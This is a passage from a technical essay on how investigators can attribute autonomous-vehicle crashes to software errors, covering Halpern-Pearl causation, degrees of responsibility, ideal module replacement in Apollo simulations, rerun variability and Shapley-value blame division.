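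An error's degree of responsibility depends on how many other things would have to change before the outcome depended on that error, so a degree of 1/2 does not mean half the blame. Suppose three computers vote on whether the road is clear, the car drives on if at least two say it is, and all three are wrong. One computer would have to change its vote before the outcome depended on either of the others, so each has a degree of 1/2. In Chockler and Halpern's example, a candidate wins an election 11–0. Five other people would have to switch before any one voter's vote decided the result, so each voter has a degree of 1/6.

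| Case | Degree for each cause | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Scooter collision, three errors | 1 | 3 |
| Lorry crash, two errors | 1/2 | 1 |
| Three computers, all wrong | 1/2 | 1 1/2 |
| Election won 11–0 | 1/6 | 1 5/6 |
| Election won 6–5 | 1, for each of the six winning votes | 6 |

The degrees in the lorry case add up to 1 only because of how that case is built. A degree measures how close the outcome came to depending on an error, not the error's size. In Halpern's example, one voter has 1,000 votes and another has one. If the first voter can split those votes, both voters are causes of their candidate's victory, and the voter with one vote still gets a degree of 1/2. Dividing responsibility for a crash into shares that always add up to 1 requires a different calculation, such as the Shapley value.

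The degree of responsibility is more useful for measuring how exposed a system is to the failure of individual components. Chockler and Halpern suggest that no component in a fault-tolerant design should have a high degree of responsibility for an outcome. If a safe stop depends on one component alone, that component has a degree of 1 and no backup.

They also define a degree of blame, which is the expected degree of responsibility given what someone knew before acting. For example, suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner and only one has live bullets, but nobody knows which one. That marksman's degree of responsibility is 1 and the others' is 0, but each marksman's degree of blame is 1/10. A court might instead base blame on what the person should have known. The difference between blame and responsibility matters when a company puts a car on the road with a known weakness, because the software's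 degree of responsibility can be the same whether or not anyone knew.

### The choice of variables

Halpern and Pearl say that an event is a cause only relative to a particular model, so an investigator can change the result by changing the model while keeping the same definition of a cause. They consider this a strength, because it turns a vague argument about causes into a more specific one about which model describes the situation better.

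Whether an error counts as a cause depends partly on what the analyst includes in the causal model. If a model of the scooter collision has no variable for the list of permitted labels, the list can't count as a cause. In Tempe, the NTSB in effect treated the software's errors as background and looked for causes among the safeguards.

Whether an error counts as a cause also depends on which values each variable can take. Suppose one module delays braking by 300 milliseconds and another by 200, and the car crashes if the total exceeds 250. Removing the longer delay would have prevented the crash, but removing the shorter one would not. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, the shorter delay is not a cause if the longer one could only have been 300 or 0. It is a cause if the longer one could have been 100, because 100 plus 200 exceeds the limit and 100 alone does not. Under Halpern's revision,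 the shorter delay is not a cause in either case, because the investigator can't replace the longer delay with one that never happened.

Degrees of responsibility are just as sensitive to which scenarios the investigator allows. In the detailed lorry model, the missed lorry has a degree of 1 if the investigator allows a scenario where a braking command gets past the control fault, but the degree falls back to 1/2 if that scenario is ruled out as contradicting the fault.

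### What counts as correct behaviour?

Two cases can have the same form of equation but require different judgments about cause. In a case that Halpern discusses, an assassin decides not to poison someone's coffee, but a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway. The victim survives if there is no poison or if there is an antidote, so the equation has the same form as the lorry equation. Halpern and Pearl's basic definition therefore counts the antidote as a cause of the survival, although most people would say it did nothing.

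Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock responded by adding a ranking of how normal situations are. An imagined situation can show that something was a cause only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. A situation in which the coffee is poisoned does not meet this condition, so the antidote no longer counts as a cause. Their paper, *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), cites experiments in which people were more likely to call an action a cause if it broke a moral rule or a policy. It also reports a similar effect when something did not work as it should.

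The ranking makes late braking a cause of the scooter collision, because the design requires braking on time. It is less clear whether the wrong label was a cause. If the software normally recognises mobility scooters, a correct label is more normal than the wrong one, so the mistake is a cause. But if "pedestrian" was the best label available, a perfect label would have been unusual, and the wrong label may not count as a cause even though a better one would have prevented the collision.

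Whether an error counts as a cause can therefore depend on where the norm comes from. Halpern points out that a seat belt that breaks in a crash may count as a cause of death if it fell short of the legal standard. If it met the standard, people would blame the circumstances of the crash. Uber's one-second braking pause in Tempe worked as Uber intended, so it was normal by the company's own standard, but waiting a second before braking for someone in the road was abnormal by the standard of a careful driver.

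"Normal" can mean either usual or proper, and a learned system's usual behaviour can be improper, as when a detector mislabels every mobility scooter. *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* (2015) criticises Halpern and Hitchcock's treatment of normality and proposes representing norms separately. That separation would suit crash investigations, because a frequent error can still be serious.

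Halpern concedes that modellers could reject almost any claim of causation by choosing a ranking that suits them, though psychological research limits which rankings are plausible. A company investigating its own crash has an interest in which ranking is used, so its report should at least state the one it chose so that readers can see what would change under another.

### Does any error deserve the name "root"?

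None of these definitions distinguishes a root cause from other causes. In the scooter collision, all three errors are causes, and each has a degree of 1. Calling one of them the root cause requires a further reason, and the usual reasons lead to different choices.

The earliest error is one candidate for the cause. In the scooter case, that might be the wrong label, the decision to leave mobility scooters off the list, or the earlier choice of training data. But it is always possible to look for an earlier error, and an early error may be harmless without later ones. Another candidate is the most abnormal error, which is probably the late braking because it broke an explicit design requirement. A third is the error that is easiest to repair, which might be different from both if engineers could simply make the car slow down whenever it is unsure of a label.

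Exponent's analysis of the dragging in San Francisco named the car's misidentification of the collision as a side impact as the root cause. This was not the earliest error, because a tracking error had led to it. It was arguably the most useful error to repair, but that doesn't show that it contributed more to the dragging than the map error did.

Naming one root makes the most sense when an error sets off a chain. In the Apollo example, correcting the bad filter in the prediction module would have removed the whole problem, while changing the planner would only have hidden it. "Root" can then be defined fairly exactly as an error that leads to the others and does not result from another error in the model. By that standard, the scooter collision has two roots, because the label led to the bad forecast but not to the late braking. The dragging also has at least two, the tracking error and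 the map error. The side impact that Exponent named is not a root.

It is also practical to name only a few causes, because engineers can't repair everything at once and whoever issues a recall has to identify a defect. People also select causes in fairly predictable ways. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, finds experimental support for Hart and Honoré's view that people tend to pick out abnormal events and deliberate human choices.

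According to Wright and Puppe, the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill held that people pick one condition as "the cause" to suit their purpose, and that science and philosophy give no basis for the preference. Halpern illustrates the point with a drunk 18-year-old who dies in a single-vehicle crash. A road engineer may blame the sharp bend, a politician the legal drinking age, and a psychologist a recent break-up, and each may have found something worth changing.

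Naming a single root cause can also end an investigation too early and leave the other errors uncorrected. The Cruise recall raised the same concern, and accident researchers have similar complaints about root cause analysis in general.

According to Wright and Puppe, American legal guidance lumped causation and responsibility together for 75 years, until the American Law Institute separated "factual causation" from "scope of liability". A crash report could make a similar separation by first listing every error that passes the but-for test, and every set of errors that engineers would have had to correct together to prevent the crash. It could then recommend which error to repair first and explain why, without calling that error the root cause.

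## Can investigators find the cause by replacing one module at a time?

To list every error that passes the but-for test, an investigator has to work out what would have happened without each one. For a driving system, the most direct method is ideal replacement, in which engineers rerun the failed drive in a simulator and substitute the correct output for one module's actual output. If the car no longer crashes, that module's output was a but-for cause. Uber could not establish this for any single module when it reran the Tempe crash, because the rerun included all of the company's changes at once.

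Engineers can't delete a module's output, because the next module needs it as input. Wan and colleagues' 2024 tool instead replaces it with the correct output, taken from the simulator, which already stores every object's true position.

### How the tool works

The tool runs Apollo in a simulator called LGSVL and can replace four of its five main modules.

| Module | Ideal replacement |
|---|---|
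| Perception | The simulator's own record of the objects around the car |
| Prediction | The path that each object will actually follow in the scenario |
| Localisation | The car's true position |
| Control | Movement exactly along the planned path |
| Planning | None, because nobody has a planner that always finds the best path in time |

It uses these replacements in a fixed order:

1. It replaces every module except planning. If the violation still happens, it names planning as the cause.
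2. Otherwise, it replaces perception, prediction, control and localisation one at a time, and names the first module whose replacement prevents the violation.
3. It then looks for the message from that module that developers should examine.

A test drive of one or two minutes can include 600 to 1,200 runs of a single module, so the last step uses a binary search. The tool corrects the module's output from the middle of the drive onwards. If that prevents the violation, it tries starting later, and if not, earlier. Each rerun halves the range, so about ten reruns are enough for 1,000 messages. The search ends at the last message where starting the correction still prevents the violation.

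That message marks the last chance to avoid the crash, which may come well after the first error. Wan and colleagues chose it because perception and prediction often make mistakes about distant objects and correct them in time. For planning, the tool instead picks the first planned path that breaks a driving rule, since even a perfect planner can't prevent a crash once the car is too close to stop.

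*Demo*, a short companion paper by Wan, Huai and colleagues, describes a car that stopped permanently because of two obstacles beside the road. It stayed stopped even when ideal versions replaced every module except planning, so the tool identified planning as the cause. In the full paper, Wan and colleagues then compared the code that the planner ran in this failure with the code it ran in a similar drive without a failure. This cut the search from 400,000 lines to 53, including the faulty ones. Comparing lines of code is of little use for a whole drive, but it can work once a tool has isolated one run of one module.

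### Why reruns drift apart

Two runs of the same simulated scenario rarely match exactly. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) reported that many Apollo failures were not fully reproducible, even with identical settings. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the variation to timing. Apollo's planner always produces the same path from the same input, but messages from the other modules arrive at slightly different times in each run, so the planner's input changes.

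Huai and colleagues reran 658 simulated collisions nine times each. Each rerun reproduced 86% to 91% of the collisions, but only 471 (72%) recurred in all nine. Each rerun reproduced roughly half to two-thirds of the other 187.

This drift is a problem for a tool that replaces particular messages, because the same message may not exist in the rerun. Wan and colleagues therefore match messages by the car's position, velocity and acceleration. They divide each quantity into small steps and treat messages from the same step as equivalent. With steps of 0.2 metres, for example, a message the planner sent at position (3, 1) matches one it sent at (3.1, 1.05) in another run, if the car's velocity and acceleration were also the same.

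Matching helps the tool select which messages to replace, but the rerun can still end differently by chance. Huai and colleagues avoid this by reconstructing the planner's recorded inputs and running the planner alone. Their method reproduced the faulty planned path for all 658 collisions. Because it leaves out the closed loop, it can show which path the planner would have chosen at a given moment, but not whether the car would still have crashed.

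### Accuracy when there is only one fault

Wan and colleagues tested their tool on eight real bugs, seven in planning and one in perception. They searched 9,711 accepted code changes for fixes to driving violations, but could reconstruct only six bugs, and took two more from earlier research. The tool identified the right module and the right message every time. It took two to four minutes for each planning bug and 17 minutes for the perception bug, because that one needed more reruns.

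Because there were only eight bugs, nearly all in one module, Wan and colleagues also inserted faults into every module's output to cause five kinds of collision. The faults included missed objects, wrong speeds and wrong steering commands. The tool again identified the right module in every case. It picked the wrong message only once, for a control fault, and that message was less than a second from a faulty one. This was probably because the rerun drifted from the original drive, so some of the original vehicle states never occurred. They report an overall accuracy of more than 98% for messages.

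These results are strong evidence that the method works for single faults. But each test case had only one known fault, so the results provide little evidence about how the method would handle several.

Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool assumes a single faulty module, but argue that two faulty modules are unlikely to cause the same violation. Some companies' cars drive up to 18,000 miles between disengagements, the moments when the automated system stops driving. By their reasoning, the chance of a particular bug occurring in any one mile is below 1 in 18,000, and the chance of two independent bugs causing the same violation approaches 1 in 18,000², or 1 in 324 million.

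That calculation uses the rate of failures to estimate the rate of errors. Errors that cause a failure only in combination are harmless on their own, so they can be much more common than failures. If a wrong label and late braking each occurred independently in one mile in 100, they would coincide in one mile in 10,000, which is more often than one in 18,000. Many errors are also not independent, since a wrong label can lead to a wrong forecast and darkness can affect several modules at once.

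### What the tool would do with combined errors

The tool could miss one of the errors behind the scooter collision. Suppose the half-second braking delay was in the planning module. The tool would first replace everything except planning. With a correct forecast, the car would slow down early and miss the man despite the delay, so the tool would rule out planning as the cause. It would then correct perception and stop, because this would also prevent the collision. Developers would learn about the wrong label but not the late braking, although fixing either would have prevented the collision.

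The table gives the tool's likely answers for this case and three others.

| Case | Single replacements that prevent the crash | Module named |
|---|---|---|
| Scooter collision, delay in planning | Perception or prediction | Perception |
| Scooter collision, delay in control | Perception, prediction or control | Perception |
| Lorry crash, missed lorry and lost braking command | None | None |
| Lorry crash, missed lorry and a planner that would not have braked anyway | None | Planning |

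If the delay was in control, replacing any one of three modules would prevent the crash, and a tool would name whichever it checked first. There is a reason to check perception before prediction. The ideal forecasts come straight from the scenario and don't depend on perception, so replacing prediction can prevent a crash that began with a perception error, even if prediction handled its input as well as it could. Checking perception first gives the right answer in that case, but it doesn't help investigators choose between a wrong label and a separate control delay.

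A fairer test of the prediction module would supply the best possible forecast from the input it actually received. The simulator can't provide that forecast, and, as Kästner and colleagues point out, learned components have no specification that defines it.

Replacing either module alone does not prevent the lorry crash, so the tool would finish without identifying any module. If the planner would have ignored the lorry anyway, the tool would identify planning as the cause and never test perception.

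The lack of an ideal planner causes two further problems. First, the tool misses planner weaknesses that matter only when inputs are imperfect. These could be serious in practice, because no planner on a real road gets perfect inputs, and coping with doubtful labels and forecasts is part of its job. Second, the tool can wrongly attribute a collision to the planner. If a pedestrian steps out too late for any car to stop, the collision will happen even with perfect inputs, and the tool will identify planning as the cause.

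Engineers can partly solve the first problem without a perfect planner. In the scooter case, they could keep the wrong label and forecast but make the simulated car brake at the moment its design requires. The car would stop short of the scooter, which would show that the delay was a but-for cause too.

Masking is harder to detect. If two errors cancel, the car drives safely and nobody has a reason to investigate. In a failed drive, correcting one module might prevent the original crash but expose another error that causes a different crash. An investigator who records only whether the car crashed would wrongly conclude that the correction made no difference.

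### What happened when researchers corrected several parts

Nushi and colleagues ran an early study of combined repairs on a captioning system. Paid workers supplied the correct outputs, as a simulator does for driving. Across 1,000 images, the gains from correcting the detector, language model and ranker separately add up to 27.5 percentage points, while correcting all three together gained 29.1, so the interaction was only 1.6 points.

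A small figure like this can result from large interactions that cancel out. Suppose a system with two parts fails on 20 images. For ten of them, correcting either part is enough, but the other ten need both corrections. Each correction alone repairs ten images, and the two together repair all 20. The separate gains add up to the joint gain, even though the parts interact on every image. An engineer who looked only at the totals might treat the parts as independent and miss that half of the failures need both corrections.

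The experiment can't rule out something similar. Three parts can be corrected in eight combinations, and Nushi and colleagues reported five: none, each part alone, and all three. The interaction of 1.6 points is therefore the sum of three pairwise interactions and one three-way interaction, which the published results don't separate.

More detailed results for the detector suggest that some corrections made captions worse. Correcting only the objects in its word lists raised the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 69.1%. Correcting only the activities lowered it slightly, to 57.1%, and correcting both gave 68.0%, less than correcting objects alone. These drops are about ten images in 1,000, so they may be due to chance. But correct words did make some individual captions worse. The language model had trouble forming sensible sentences with some of the corrected activities, and produced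 phrases such as "A woman holding an office". The caption about a teddy bear wearing glasses got worse in a similar way.

The gains also depended on what the workers could change. They could add or remove words in the detector's list, but they could only reject the language model's bad sentences. For the ranker, they could only choose from the ten best captions, and for 19.2% of the images most workers found no good caption among them. The language model's gain of 1.5 points therefore measures the value of filtering its output. A language model that wrote better sentences might have helped much more, especially with a corrected word list.

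### How many combinations and how many reruns?

A tool that stops at the first successful replacement saves too little time to justify the information it loses. Apollo's four replaceable modules allow 16 combinations, including the original run with no replacements. Investigators can usually test them all, and the results would show every set of modules whose correction prevents the crash. In the lorry case, correcting perception and control together would prevent the crash, though correcting either alone would not. Investigators could later use the same results to divide blame among the modules.

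Testing every combination of replacements matters most when several single replacements prevent the failure, when none does, or when a correction makes things worse. It can also matter when exactly one succeeds. Suppose a crash requires a perception error and at least one of two other errors, and all three are present. Correcting the perception error alone prevents the crash. Correcting just one of the other two doesn't, but correcting both does. Investigators would learn that those two errors contributed only by correcting them together.

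Each possible correction doubles the number of combinations, so 20 errors would give more than a million. Investigators then need a way to avoid testing them all. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (2026) compares a guided search with testing every subset of objects in a scene. It counts the simulation runs each method uses, which account for most of the computation.

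Another shortcut is delta debugging, an older technique that repeatedly removes parts of a failing test to find a smaller one that still fails. Engineers could adapt it by starting with every correction in place and removing groups of them as long as the car stays safe. At the end, they couldn't remove any remaining correction without making the car unsafe. But any one of three corrections would prevent the scooter collision on its own, and a single search would find only one of them.

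Chance variation means that investigators need more reruns. One crash after a replacement shows that the replacement doesn't always prevent the crash, but one safe rerun is weak evidence that it helped, because the car might have avoided the crash anyway. For the 187 unstable collisions in Huai and colleagues' experiment, a rerun with nothing replaced had, on average, between a one-third and a one-half chance of ending safely. In another of their examples, the car avoided the collision in 16 of 20 runs. If its true chance of a safe run was 80%, an investigator would need 14 safe reruns in a row before chance became an unlikely explanation at the usual 5% threshold.

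*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) runs each candidate test 30 times by default. It first groups the failures by type, so that a different failure doesn't count as a repeat of the original. It then uses one statistical test to compare how often the failure occurs and another to check that its characteristics are similar. Testing each of Apollo's 16 combinations 30 times would require 480 runs, or 8 to 16 hours on one machine at one to two minutes per run. That is reasonable for a serious crash but not for every failed test.

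Valle and colleagues limit the number of runs by testing a candidate once and repeating the test only if the original failure doesn't appear. In tests with lifts and a small mobile robot, they also found that shorter versions of a scenario often reproduced the failure more reliably than the full version. A crash investigator could shorten the scenario too, but starting the simulation later might remove an early error, such as a wrong label, that helped create the situation.

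Small samples are a particular problem outside simulation. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) tested a small physical vehicle on an indoor track. It left the track or hit an obstacle in four of eight runs. When the researchers gave its planner the true obstacle positions from a motion-capture system, it completed all eight. They concluded that perception caused the failures. But even if the replacement had made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The result also doesn't show that the planner coped well with imperfect inputs.

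In ordinary simulation, the same vehicle had no failures in eight runs, even when it used its own perception module. The simulated sensor data was too clean to cause the errors that occurred on the real track. Investigators therefore need to check that the simulator reproduces the original failure, through the same errors, before they replace any module.

### Why a perfect replacement may not predict a real repair

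Ideal replacement corrects everything a module produces, including details that nobody suspected. If perfect perception prevents the scooter collision, the reason may be the correct label, or it may be a more accurate speed or position. To test the label, engineers should change only the label.

Even a precise test of this kind doesn't show what a realistic improvement to a module would achieve. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) studied a system that estimates depth from a pair of cameras and uses the result to detect cars and pedestrians. With perfect depth estimates, one car detector's score rose from 39.91 to 68.06 out of 100. But when the researchers trained a depth model with a lower average error, the score fell from 39.91 to 38.75, even after they retrained the detector to work with the new model.

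The new depth model was more accurate at close range but less accurate at long range, where most of the cars were. Its average had improved because of nearby points, which mattered less for detecting cars. Switching to the new model also lowered one pedestrian detector's score from 34.42 to 27.64, even though the researchers tested that detector only on nearby pedestrians, where the depth estimates had improved. They suspected that noisier data about distant pedestrians had disrupted the detector's training. When they trained it only on nearby pedestrians, the new depth model raised its score from 30.53 to 34.20.

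Wu and colleagues also constructed an example of masking in which two models make opposite errors and a third uses the pattern in those errors to answer perfectly. Replacing one of the first two with a perfect model makes the third worse, because it loses information that the errors carried, and retraining can't restore it.

A successful ideal replacement is therefore good evidence that a module's output mattered to a particular failure, but weaker evidence that working on the module will help. Before choosing a repair, engineers can rerun the failed case with the improved module, if it exists. If it doesn't, they can apply only some of the corrections, as Nushi and colleagues suggest. In the scooter case, they might supply the right label in only 80% of camera frames, or supply it half a second late, and see whether the car still stops in time.

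## Can blame be divided into percentages?

After testing every combination of corrections, an investigator knows which ones would have prevented a crash. The people who have to act on the results may want a simpler summary, such as 50% of the blame for perception, 30% for prediction and 20% for planning. But interacting errors cause part of the damage jointly, and somebody has to decide how to divide that part among them.

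The problem appears even in a sales forecast with two errors. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (Mei and Lin, 2026) describes a model that multiplies a predicted price of $2 by a predicted volume of 16 to forecast sales of $32. The true price is $1 and the true volume is 10, so actual sales are $10 and the forecast is $22 too high.

Analysts often explain such a gap by correcting one component at a time and crediting each with the resulting change. Correcting the price first lowers the forecast from $32 to $16, and then correcting the volume lowers it to $10, so price is credited with $16 of the gap and volume with $6. In the opposite order, volume is credited with $12 and price with $10, so the order of correction determines which error appears larger.

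The price error alone would have added $10, and the volume error alone $6. The remaining $6 is an interaction that exists only because both numbers were wrong, and correcting either one first removes all of it. Mei and Lin recommend averaging each correction's effect over every possible order, which assigns $13 to price and $9 to volume.

### The Shapley value

This average is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members. For a crash, the members are the errors. Let N be the set of all n errors, and let v(S) be the crash rate when only the errors in the set S are present. The share of error i is:

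φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out error i, and |S| is the number of errors in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the errors in S come before i. The second bracket is the amount error i adds to the crash rate when the errors in S are already present. Removing the errors one by one from the full set gives the same average.

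Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, list four rules that only this formula satisfies:

- **Efficiency:** The shares add up to the total.
- **Symmetry:** Two errors that always add the same amount get equal shares.
- **Null player:** An error that never changes the result gets nothing.
- **Linearity:** If two sets of results are added together, each error's shares add together too.

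Someone who gives up one of these rules can divide the total differently. Mei and Lin also describe a method based on logarithms that doesn't depend on order but generally breaks the linearity rule. For the sales forecast, it assigns about $13.10 to price and $8.90 to volume.

### Three errors and eight crash rates

The following crash rates are invented. Suppose engineers simulate one driving scenario many times with each combination of three errors.

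| Errors present | Crash rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Perception | 0 |
| Prediction | 0 |
| Planning | 0.10 |
| Perception and prediction | 0.30 |
| Perception and planning | 0.20 |
| Prediction and planning | 0.20 |
| All three | 0.90 |

The real system has all three errors and crashes in 90% of runs. Repairing perception alone would leave the prediction and planning errors and lower the crash rate to 20%, a cut of 70 percentage points. Repairing prediction alone would also cut the rate by 70 points, and repairing planning alone would cut it by 60. These cuts add up to 200 points, more than twice the crash rate.

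If engineers repair the modules one after another, the credits add up to 0.90 but depend on the order.

| Order of repair | Perception | Prediction | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception, prediction, planning | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Perception, planning, prediction | 0.70 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Prediction, perception, planning | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Prediction, planning, perception | 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
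| Planning, perception, prediction | 0.30 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Planning, prediction, perception | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0.30** | **0.30** | **0.30** |

The perception team could claim credit for most of the improvement if it finished first, but if it finished last, after planning and then prediction, its work would appear worthless because the car would already have stopped crashing. The Shapley value for each module is 0.30, or a third of the blame.

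These equal shares come from the errors' individual effects and their interactions. The planning error alone causes a crash rate of 0.10. The perception and prediction errors cause no crashes separately but a crash rate of 0.30 together, so their interaction is 0.30. The perception and planning errors together cause a rate of 0.20, and planning alone accounts for 0.10 of it, so their interaction is 0.10. The interaction between prediction and planning is also 0.10. These effects add up to 0.60, and the remaining 0.30 is a three-way interaction that occurs only when all three errors are present.

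The Shapley value splits each interaction equally among the errors involved. Perception gets half of 0.30, half of 0.10 and a third of 0.30, for a total of 0.30. Planning also gets 0.30, but 0.10 of that comes from the planning error alone.

Calculating Shapley values requires the rates for all eight combinations, but Nushi and colleagues reported only five.

Shares can also be negative. In the earlier example of masking, the planning error alone makes the car stop a metre too close to obstacles, but the perception error cancels this effect. The perception error gets a share of −1/2 and the planning error gets 1/2. The total is zero, so the shares cannot be expressed as percentages of it, even though the system contains a dangerous error.

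### Why the separate repairs add up to too much

Epidemiologists often face this problem because most diseases have several causes. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) defines a "sufficient cause" as a minimal set of conditions that inevitably produces a disease, and a "component cause" as any condition in that set. Removing any component prevents the cases that the set would have produced.

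The invented crash rates fit this model. Of 100 drives with all three errors, 90 end in a crash. The rates would arise if 10 of those crashes needed only the planning error, 30 needed the perception and prediction errors, 10 needed perception and planning, 10 needed prediction and planning, and 30 needed all three. Repairing perception would then prevent 70 crashes. Adding up the crashes prevented by each of the three repairs gives 200, because the sum counts each crash that needed two errors twice and each crash that needed all three errors three times.

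Rothman and Greenland give a medical example with hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer per 100,000 person-years. The rate is 1 for people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 for those who only drink, 4 for those who only smoke and 12 for those who do both. Among people who do both, smoking accounts for 9 of every 12 cases (75%) and alcohol for 8 of every 12 (67%). The percentages add up to more than 100 because some cases needed both.

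Treating such percentages as shares of a fixed total leads to bad arguments. When some scientists proposed in the 1970s that up to 40% of cancer was due to exposures at work, others replied that smoking, diet and alcohol already accounted for most of the 100%. Rothman and Greenland call this reply fallacious, because one case can have several causes. A perception team would make the same mistake if it argued that perception could account for few crashes because prediction and planning accounted for most of them.

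Epidemiologists also have a version of the Shapley value. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* describes a study of chronic cough in which smoking accounted for 41.2% of cases, and smoking and workplace dust together accounted for 51.2%. If smoking is counted first, dust is assigned only the remaining 10.0%. Averaging each factor's share over both orders gives shares that add up to the joint 51.2%.

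However, the average measures something different from the original percentages. For the cancer rates, it gives smoking 50%, alcohol 42% and the background rate 8%, but people who smoke and drink would have had 75% fewer cases if they had never smoked.

### Shares in a causal graph

To make a table of which combinations of errors cause a crash, engineers have to rerun the system with each combination. *Causal structure-based root cause analysis of outliers* (Budhathoki, Minorics and colleagues, 2022) uses a structural causal model to calculate shares of blame for a single unusual event. The model's causal graph shows which variables affect which, and each variable's equation includes a noise term for everything else that affects it.

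1. The method uses the recorded values to work out what each noise term must have been.
2. It replaces some of these terms with random draws from their normal range, and calculates how likely an outcome at least as extreme as the real one would then be.
3. It credits each variable with the fall in that probability, measured on a logarithmic scale, and averages over every order of replacement.

The credits add up to the event's outlier score, which is −log P, where P is the probability, under normal conditions, of an outcome at least that extreme. In a hypothetical example, a shopping website responds very slowly to one customer, and the four services behind it are all slow. The method gives 58% of the score to the web service and 40% to the database, but only 1% each to the shipping and buying services, which were about as slow as expected given the delays elsewhere.

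Separating a part's own error from the errors it inherits would change the result for the scooter collision. Ideal replacement would assign a third of the blame each to perception, prediction and braking. Budhathoki and colleagues' method would assign almost none to prediction, because the prediction routine did what it always does with a pedestrian label.

The method would then divide the score between the label and the braking according to how rare each error was. Suppose the software mislabels one mobility scooter in 10 and brakes late in one encounter in 100, independently. A crash that needs both errors has a probability of 1 in 1,000. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the label contributes 1 and the braking 2, so late braking gets two-thirds of the blame although both errors were necessary. The order in which the errors are considered doesn't matter here, because the logarithm turns the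 product of their probabilities into a sum.

Budhathoki and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 random causal graphs, introducing one to five root causes for each outlier. With the correct graph, it ranked those causes better than a simple method that looks for the most unusual values. Its rankings got worse as they deleted 10%, 20% and 40% of the graph's links, but were no worse than the simple method's. All the equations were linear, which makes them easier to learn than the behaviour of a driving system. In a real case, the method attributed four days of extreme flow in an English river almost entirely to high flows upstream, which was already apparent from the raw data.

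Okati, Garrido Mejia and colleagues, who include two of the method's creators, later critiqued it in *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge* (2024). They point out that data alone can't reveal the full causal model, and that the method relies on its equations in rare conditions where there is little data to check them. Estimating the score of a one-in-a-million event directly also takes at least a million samples. Their faster alternatives assume a single root cause, so they don't suit crashes with several causes. *Causal-discovery-based root-cause analysis and its application in time-series prediction error diagnosis* (2024) adds that Shapley scores may miss a fault that is smaller than the ordinary noise in the data.

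### Changes over time and the cost of the calculation

A wrong label three seconds before a crash may matter more than the same wrong label one second before it. In *Counterfactual-based Root Cause Analysis for Dynamical Systems* (2024), Weilbach, Gerwinn and colleagues therefore treat each variable at each moment as a separate possible cause. They train a neural network on recordings of normal behaviour, then ask whether the failure would have disappeared if one part had behaved normally at one moment. They found more root causes when they replaced both a part's own rule of behaviour and any outside disturbance to it than when they replaced only the disturbance.

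This approach creates so many possible causes that an exact Shapley calculation is impossible. Weilbach and colleagues test only one replacement at a time and ignore interactions, partly because they consider it unlikely that several root causes occur at exactly the same moment. But errors can combine even when they happen at different times, as in the scooter collision, where late braking followed a wrong label. Testing single replacements would also miss both errors in the lorry crash.

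Feedback loops are another difficulty. *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs* (Schkoda and Janzing, 2026) traces outliers through loops when the causal graph is unknown. The method requires linear equations and a strong disturbance, and its shortlist of possible root causes can include variables in the same loop as the true one.

The exact calculation is manageable for four modules, which have 24 possible orders, but not for 20 errors, which have about 2.4 billion billion.

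The usual shortcut is to sample orders at random and average the results. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* suggests at least 1,000 orders for reasonable accuracy. With 20 errors, each order takes 21 runs, from no errors corrected to all 20, so 1,000 orders would take 21,000 runs, or about two to four weeks on one machine at one to two minutes per run. Each share could still be wrong by several percentage points, because a single run records only whether the car crashed.

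### Do the shares mean anything?

The Shapley value can give two errors equal shares of the blame whether or not correcting just one would have prevented the failure, which is the distinction that matters most to someone choosing a repair. If two errors cause a crash only together, each gets a share of 1/2, and correcting either would have prevented the crash. In the simple model of the lorry crash, where each error was sufficient, each also gets 1/2, but correcting only one would not have prevented the crash.

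The same thing happens on a larger scale in *Structural limits of single-barrier reform in algorithmic recourse*, which simulates 11 barriers that people face in getting algorithmic decisions corrected. No barrier has a Shapley share above 11%. In one version of the simulation, the success rate was 4.5% under the best reform of a single layer of barriers and 96.8% under a coordinated reform. The paper describes its shares as an allocation under a chosen model, not a causal claim.

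*Shapley Sets* (Sivill and Flach, 2023) gives the example of a model whose output is X₁ + 2X₂X₃. If each input changes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 3 and each input gets a share of 1. But changing X₂ or X₃ back to 0 lowers the output by 2, while changing X₁ back lowers it by only 1. The paper proposes giving credit to groups of interacting inputs, so X₁ would get 1 and the pair X₂ and X₃ would get 2. In the crash table, all three errors interact, so this method would put them in one group with a share of 0.90. This avoids an arbitrary division but doesn't help engineers decide where to start.

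Shares also depend on the baseline, meaning what the investigator substitutes for an error. A simulator can supply a correct label, whereas Budhathoki and colleagues substitute normal behaviour. If the detector mislabels every mobility scooter, the mistake is normal for scooters, so it contributes −log 1, or zero. Late braking then gets all the blame, even though a correct label would have prevented the collision. Normal behaviour is therefore a poor baseline for finding a learned system's habitual mistakes.

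Even when researchers agree on the baseline and the causal graph, they disagree about how to divide the credit. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares several versions of the Shapley value when one input affects the output both directly and through a second input. One version gives the first input no credit for its indirect effect. Another uses only orders in which causes come before their effects, so the first input gets no credit for interacting with the second. The paper proposes dividing the credit among the links in the graph instead of among the inputs.

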